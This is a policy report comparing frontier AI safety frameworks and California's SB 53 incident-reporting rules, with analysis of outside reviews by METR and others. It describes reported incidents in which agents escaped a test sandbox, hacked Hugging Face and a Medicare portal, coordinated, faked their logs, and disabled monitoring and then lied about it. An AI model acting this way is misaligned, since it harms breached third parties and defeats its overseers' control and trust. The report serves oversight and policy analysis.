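All these regimes cover biological and chemical weapons, but companies differ in how they describe the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The table compares the second of three tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the early 2025 wording of Anthropic's policy, and the definition of catastrophic risk quoted in the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53.

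| | Who gets help | What kind of help counts | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and then use it | None |
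| SB 53 | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | None |

Suppose a model helps a novice produce a dangerous pathogen but does not help them release it. The model would reach OpenAI's second tier but arguably not Anthropic's threshold, which covers use as well as production. Under SB 53, it would count if the help were expert-level and the risk of mass casualties were foreseeable and material.

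Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company use a competitor's model as the baseline, which can greatly change the measured effect of a new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice succeeds at a task 1% of the time with 2021 tools, 3% with competitors' current models and 3.3% with a new model. The new model more than triples the novice's chances compared with 2021 tools, but raises them by only a tenth compared with competitors' models. If two companies had equally capable models and used different baselines, both could report their results honestly, and a legislator who read only the conclusions would think the models were very different.

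A single company's wording also changes over time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. A legislator who wants to know whether models are getting closer to a threshold has to check whether the threshold itself has changed.

OpenAI describes its testing in more detail than its wording. Before releasing a model, it:

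1. Runs automated tests that approximate the dangerous capability, with a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have reached a new tier.
2. Looks at further evidence if necessary, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or expensive outside evaluations.
3. Makes "a holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A low score on the automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

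OpenAI's framework is cautious in the right way, but it gives no cut-off scores, computing budgets or safety margin sizes, so an outsider couldn't repeat the decisions made under it. OpenAI also writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Setting a risk threshold depends most on these estimates, but the framework doesn't include any of them.

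The framework shows that a law can change what companies write. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much like SB 53. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, sets the damage threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 100 times higher. If legislators later cite the $1 billion figure as an industry norm, they will be citing a number that came largely from legislation.

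### From a staff survey to "very low"

A developer's published conclusion about risk can rest on little evidence. One of the best-documented cases is from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research and development in any field was very low.

Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. Anthropic summarised the answers and used them to support its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found problems at each step:

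- The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the way Anthropic framed the survey may have affected the replies. Earlier METR research had also found that people answer such surveys with poor calibration.
- Anthropic's summary counted one missing response as a "no".
- The argument considered full automation of research but overlooked the danger from a model that greatly speeds research up without fully automating it.

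A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 20 people answer and all of them say that the model can't do a researcher's job, the 95% upper bound on the share of all users who would say it can is still about 14%. With one answer missing, the bound rises only to about 15%. The missing answer could still be important if it came from a skilled user who got the model to do the job. A capability threshold depends on the best performance anyone can get from the model, so that one user may be better evidence than 19 who don't succeed.

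Even a perfect survey would measure only what users believe about the model. Concluding that risk is "very low" also requires judgements about whether those beliefs are accurate, what would follow if the model could automate research, and how likely that outcome is to end in catastrophe.

METR still agreed with the conclusion because, by its May review, it had its own test results for Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A legislator who recorded only that an outside reviewer had agreed would miss that the published evidence didn't justify the claim.

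### How researchers scored the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, applies 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each company's score on each criterion comes with supporting quotations, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

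Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

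The second row, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it turns that into limits, matters most for setting thresholds. A legislator who combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would still have less than half of what the researchers looked for here, the lowest share of any row. Companies could improve a lot on governance by copying one another.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. To score well, a company would have to state the probability and severity of harm it accepts, then derive paired limits for the model and its safeguards. For example, if a model completes a simulated cyberattack in 10% of runs, the safeguards might have to stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. Most companies instead use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

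Other gaps could let broken commitments go unnoticed. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

These scores have several limits. They measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The criteria mostly check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also lead author of the ideal framework they used as a benchmark. A nuclear regulator's standards may be too demanding for a field this young, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

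The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI has published a new framework since they were assigned. The researchers complained that companies had weakened some commitments without explaining why. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes, which should make unexplained changes less common.

### The allegations against OpenAI

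SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, so vague wording has legal consequences. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has publicly tested this twice.

The first accusation came in February 2026, after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk without applying the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

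OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start. But when a company clarifies a rule in the same document that applies it, it is hard to tell whether the rule ever constrained the company.

The second accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier in every category but published none. The allegation covers a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies can choose their own rules under SB 53, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

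OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

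It is debatable whether OpenAI promised, as the accusation suggests, to publish a risk tier for every model and category. In its framework, the company commits to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and sets no tiers for harmful manipulation.

The missing loss-of-control assessment looks more serious than the missing labels. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, and the law requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. OpenAI also said in its framework that it would document the results in its model reports. Either OpenAI assessed loss of control and should have published a summary, or it did not and the framework described its practices inaccurately.

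When Fortune reported the accusations, neither the attorney general nor a court had publicly ruled on them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A ruling would be useful beyond this case. If regulators punish companies for breaking detailed promises but not for making vague ones, lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer frameworks, and legislators will learn less from them.

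### What outside checking adds

An outside reviewer can catch errors like the miscounted survey answer, but how much a review proves depends on what the reviewer could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a limited review from a thorough one.

They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend that level for frontier AI in general. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

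Auditors would need different material for different claims. They might need access to the model's internals and training process to check a test result, and governance records and staff interviews to check whether a company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics, because an auditor who only confirms a company's preselected test can't discover that the test was the wrong one. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change.

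Several of the 48 listed authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, though this doesn't make the levels less useful as a vocabulary.

METR's access varied across its four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first is *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the latest is *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

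| Date of review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is very low | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Agreed as a best guess, but found the evidence far from adequate |
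| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The November finding points to a problem with turning company thresholds into law. METR had unusually good access and accepted that the risk was low, but still thought it plausible that the models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic treated as uncrossed in its report. If two well-informed organisations can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a court would also struggle to decide.

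### METR's October review

The October review, for example, agreed with a conclusion but not with the case for it. The review concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February and raised that rating to "low" in August.

Anthropic's argument has many parts, but the main ones are roughly these:

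- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to detect is unlikely, at least in a form that affects most of a model's behaviour.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

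A reviewer's reason for agreeing with a developer's risk assessment matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe undetected, a 5% chance that such a model would have harmful goals, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02%. A reviewer who accepts just the first number can only conclude that the risk is at most 2%.

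| | Chance the model is capable enough | Risk if all three numbers are right | Upper bound if only the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| More capable model | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

The company and the reviewer might both call the current risk low. After one large jump in capability, the company could still defend a release, but the reviewer would have almost no grounds for calling the risk low. The review is therefore weak evidence about the next model, even if it has the same safeguards.

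METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Because of these examples, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of how a model evaded monitoring could help other people or models do the same. Regulators could still read such material in confidence.

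METR based its review solely on Anthropic's report and ran no new tests, so the review would probably be level 1 at most under the January proposal. Lam and colleagues would call this indirect verification.

### Whether the reviewers are independent

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Such vetoes could still bias the public record of reviews, because a company that blocked an unfavourable one might leave no public trace. The same bias can arise when employers pay for a hiring audit and then don't post it.

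The November review had clearer terms on redaction. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Such disclosures let readers at least judge how much they aren't seeing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff and isn't independent, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those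 employees.

METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. It has twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and once suggested that a threshold might already have been crossed. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor is backed by the power of the state, whereas Anthropic could read METR's criticisms, change nothing and end the arrangement.

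Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor, and a new body to oversee auditors. New York's hiring law shows why such oversight matters, since the city required independent audits but rarely checked them.

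### What rule-makers could use

The number of models covered depends heavily on the law. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Another fifteen or so fell between that level and the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵. CSIS concludes that the US threshold would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The estimates may miss models whose developers disclose little, but legislators can't assume that SB 53 reaches every leading company. Anthropic, for example, may have produced much of its evidence voluntarily.

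Reports triggered by a release also miss models that are never released. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release. SB 53's summaries of internal use could cover such models, but only a state office receives those summaries.

The same report contains a rare measure of exposure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, until April 2026. Estimating the added risk would also require knowing how many of those chats sought dangerous help and how useful the answers were.

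This disclosure is also useful because it shows what a framework can leave out. Anthropic's framework scored best in the SaferAI study, but nobody could have learned from it that these filters, which the company introduced as a safeguard in May 2025, weren't running everywhere. A regulator that wants to base a rule on safeguards needs evidence that they work in practice as well as a description of them.

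These documents come out faster than most mandated records, though not always fast enough. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July and came out a month later, but METR's two reviews of it appeared 97 and 113 days after that cut-off. OpenAI plans to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it released both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between June and September 2026. Reports published when a model is released suit this pace better, provided they contain the assessments the company promised.

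Comparability is the weakest point, and better enforcement alone wouldn't fix it. The Institute for Security and Technology argues in its critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation that comparable reports and third-party audits depend on test methods, loss-of-control metrics and certified assessors that don't yet exist. It expects these to take years to develop.

Legislators could make some improvements without waiting for new science. For each capability threshold, they could require developers to publish the cut-off score, the number of test runs and successes, the computing budget and the baseline, while allowing them to give the most sensitive figures only to a regulator. Developers that test against a preset score must already have most of this information. Different companies' tests would still measure different things, but readers could see how close each model came to its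 own developer's cut-off and whether the developer later changed it.

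## Incident reports from frontier developers

Model reports mostly describe tests developers ran before release. Incident reports could add evidence of what models do when safeguards fail. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to file them since January 2026, but its definition of an incident is narrow. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California officials said the law didn't require a report. Almost everything the public knows about the breach came from other sources.

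### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under the statute, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
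4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the deception clause can apply to an incident that causes no injury or damage. The catastrophic-risk clause requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so developers would report under it only after a disaster had happened.

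The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to cover which model was involved, which safeguard failed or how many agents were running. NHTSA collects far more detail than this about even minor robotaxi collisions.

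Members of the public can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers. Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, says mandatory reporting is needed to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. But the reports are confidential, so the public gets only a yearly summary.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline than SB 53, and the EU's code of practice also covers more kinds of incident.

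| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Serious cyberattack by a model that injures nobody | Only if the damage is catastrophic or the deception clause applies | Much the same | Report within 5 days |

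The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act close to California's wording. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar clause about autonomous behaviour.

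The older definitions require a judgement about future risk, which companies could dispute. But they would let a regulator hear about a dangerous failure that happened to do little damage.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

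At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The four clauses show how the state could reach that conclusion:

- **Model weights.** Nobody was injured, so this clause couldn't apply even if someone had tampered with the weights.
- **Catastrophic risk.** SB 53's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control, so the breach was the right kind of event. But access to five datasets is nowhere near $1 billion in damage.
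- **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this caused no death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** No injury is necessary here. However, the agents were in an evaluation, and someone would have to show that their behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause leaves much room for argument. The law excludes safety evaluations from this clause only if they were designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. If agents misled their monitors in ways the test wasn't meant to provoke, the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

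Snow also testified before some of the relevant evidence came out. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than the escape does. The office later told Mission Local, more generally, that the law wasn't meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. That is a fair reason to have some threshold, but it does little to justify leaving out an attack by hundreds of autonomous agents.

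### How the facts became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' involvement only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. It acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had coordinated with one another.

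METR and Redwood Research then published the most detailed outside account, but OpenAI limited its scope. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides only weak evidence of the company's conduct, which regulators need to understand just as well to write rules about safeguards.

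Some facts came out without OpenAI's help, and possibly against its wishes. Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the filing, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

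| Information | How it became public | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face had been breached | Hugging Face's statement | No |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI's statement | No |
| The agents had coordinated and faked logs | OpenAI staff, then METR and Redwood Research | No, according to the state |
| Agents had hijacked a German website | Reuters | No |
| 27 losses of control | OpenAI's disclosures | Not as far as anyone has shown |
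| More than 80 losses of control | The attorney general's complaint | No, it came from his investigation |

OpenAI disclosed a good deal voluntarily, but it was under some pressure because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and could have traced it to OpenAI. A developer faces less pressure when its agents break into an organisation that is less likely to notice, so voluntary disclosures probably overrepresent incidents that somebody else has noticed.

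The lawsuit doesn't fill the gap in SB 53. Bonta sued under California's consumer protection and public nuisance laws, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Each proven consumer protection violation carries a penalty of $2,500 per defendant, though Bonta also wants court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has had trouble getting detailed records.

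A court has yet to rule on these allegations. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

### OpenAI's other cases and the Medicare portal

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The record is useful, and no law is known to have required it. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so we can't tell from them which kinds of misbehaviour are most common.

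Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 would have done little to help Australia. Nobody was injured, so the loss-of-control clause didn't apply, and under the law developers send ordinary reports to California and have no general duty to tell the victim. Data breach laws usually require the hacked organisation to notify others, but it can't do that until it notices the breach. When a developer discovers that its own agent was the intruder, it may be the only party that knows about the breach.

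Two cases that OpenAI described in October test the deception clause better than the Hugging Face breach. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. Boone notes that the company was using these agents internally. If the agents weren't in an evaluation, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the remaining questions are whether they used deception to subvert the monitoring and whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

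OpenAI said the behaviour might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A cautious company might file a report, while another could reasonably decide that an unexplained event hasn't demonstrated anything. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one, because any report is confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is null compliance again, except that the state knows which reports it has received.

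### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI law it had once lobbied against. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would cover incidents in which a model could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

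This would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and probably the Medicare one. It might not cover the German website if the agents took nothing confidential. It also wouldn't cover agents that disable OpenAI's own monitoring or take over its research computers, because no third party is involved. Those internal failures may be the best early evidence about loss of control. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity protections to stop models from getting around internal controls, but requiring those protections wouldn't require developers to report when they fail.

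OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want new rules. It says its own safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks similar requirements could burden smaller competitors. The request could still be good policy. Reporting an incident should cost much less than monitoring every training run, so legislators could require reports from all developers and scale the monitoring to each developer's size.

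State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work wasn't finished. In September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. That bill's clause on autonomous behaviour supports his claim, but the state would still have had to accept that the breach demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

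No amendment appears to have passed. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request, and the next one begins on 7 December. The Assembly scheduled a hearing for 27 October to review how SB 53 was working. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as work for the state to do. Its lead writer also helped lead the original California report.

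### Near misses and trivial reports

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses make up most of the available evidence for frontier AI, because the harms that SB 53 is meant to prevent have not happened. It is hard to decide how serious a failure must be to be worth reporting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers' models try to get past a control 10,000 times a year and safeguards block all but 80 of these attempts. None of the 80 injures anyone, and an official needs four hours to review each report.

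| What developers must report | Reports a year | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or catastrophe | 0 | None |
| Any successful escape or unauthorised access | 80 | 320 hours, or about two months for one person |
| Every blocked attempt as well | 10,000 | 40,000 hours, or more than 20 full-time staff |

The narrowest rule gives legislators no data to analyse. Under the middle rule, a trend could become visible fairly quickly. If incidents are independent, a yearly count of 80 would usually vary by chance by no more than about 18 in either direction, so a drop to 40 would probably be a real change. Officials would also need to know how much the agents had run, since the count could halve just because developers ran half as many tests.

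Reporting every blocked attempt would cost far more and make serious cases harder to find. A request for a forbidden file might be a routine error, and an incident in which an ordinary permission check stops a model may show only that the check works. California's disengagement reports for automated cars had the same problem.

A better compromise might be to require an individual report whenever a model gains unauthorised access or disables monitoring, and only a periodic count of blocked attempts. The rule would also have to define what counts as one incident. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700, and if two companies chose differently, their published figures would not be comparable.

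Companies also need a reason to look for near misses. Aviation provides one partly through a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that receives about 100,000 reports a year. US regulators generally waive penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but offers no similar protection from penalties, and OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents is now part of the case against it. Other developers may conclude that keeping fewer records is safer for them.

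Full immunity would be too broad, because a company could run reckless tests and then escape liability by reporting the results. A narrower protection could cover unintended failures that a company reports promptly, while leaving it liable for ignoring earlier warnings. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored such warnings in the weeks before the attack.

The EU's code asks companies to include related patterns, such as data on near misses, when they report a serious incident. This is only a partial step, because it produces no such data until a serious incident has happened.

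### What the 2027 summary can reveal

The first yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027. It must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed. At a minimum, it should show legislators whether developers reported any incidents that the office reviewed. If the office breaks the total down by clause and by internal use, legislators could also learn whether the reports concern injuries or deception.

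A total of zero could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers failed to notice an incident, or that they decided not to report one. The total could be zero even if one company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A legislator who knew only the total might misread it as a sign that little went wrong in 2026.

If companies reported only a few incidents, the office would have difficulty publishing any detail about them. By the estimates CSIS cited, only OpenAI and xAI had models above the law's compute threshold in May. If those were still the only two companies covered and the summary gave a total of three incidents, a company that had reported one would know that its competitor had reported two. The office may therefore have to leave out details such as the type of model or the date, which researchers would need to match an incident to a particular capability or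 safeguard. It must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Developers' first reports may also be incomplete. OpenAI had connected the July attack to its own testing by 21 July. If the law had applied, its report would have been due by about 5 August, weeks before METR and Redwood Research described the faked logs. The statute lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

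Timing makes trends harder to follow. If a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 and reports it on 4 January, the incident will first appear in the summary due in January 2028. Later totals could also fall if the office designates a federal reporting standard as equivalent, because developers could then comply with that standard instead, and it doesn't have to require reports to California.

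The office can send individual reports to the legislature. These would be much more useful than the summary for deciding whether to change a safeguard requirement or a capability limit. Someone still has to propose changes to the definition of an incident. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover which models and developers fall under the law, not which incidents they must report.

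## How AI safety thresholds have been set and revised

Legislators and AI companies have already set several safety thresholds, based mostly on public estimates, voluntary tests and political bargaining. Mandated records contributed very little, partly because many of the thresholds predate the laws that require those records.

### Where the compute thresholds came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the figure of 10²⁶ operations into US policy by requiring companies to report larger training runs to the government. No publicly known model had used that much computing power. California's SB 1047 used the same figure, and SB 53 kept it.

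EU negotiators agreed on a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. OpenAI hadn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, then the leading model, but outside researchers estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's threshold therefore covered GPT-4 and few other models.

The US threshold was set roughly above the size of any existing model, and the European one at about the size of the best models. Neither marks a point at which models become dangerous. They were a sensible way to pick models for closer study, and setting them required only a rough idea of how large existing models were. The executive order created a mandated record, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and nothing suggests that companies' reports under it influenced SB 53.

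The revenue threshold for large developers, the other half of SB 53's scope, came from negotiation. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Audits and incident reports could not have shown that a company with $400 million in revenue was safe enough to leave out.

### What the operations count includes

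In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This gave legislators a reason to revisit the compute threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

This matters for the law only if Anthropic and the legislators count training computing in the same way. Modern training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as coding. A figure for pretraining alone could leave out a lot of computing.

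| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Pretraining, fine-tuning, generating synthetic training data and other work meant to improve the model before release |
| SB 53 | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Kaplan's statement | Pretraining and later stages, including reinforcement learning |

The last row relies on a social media clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If the clarification is right, Kaplan's count is close to SB 53's, and most of the year's Claude models fall below the Californian threshold. They could still exceed the EU's, which is ten times lower.

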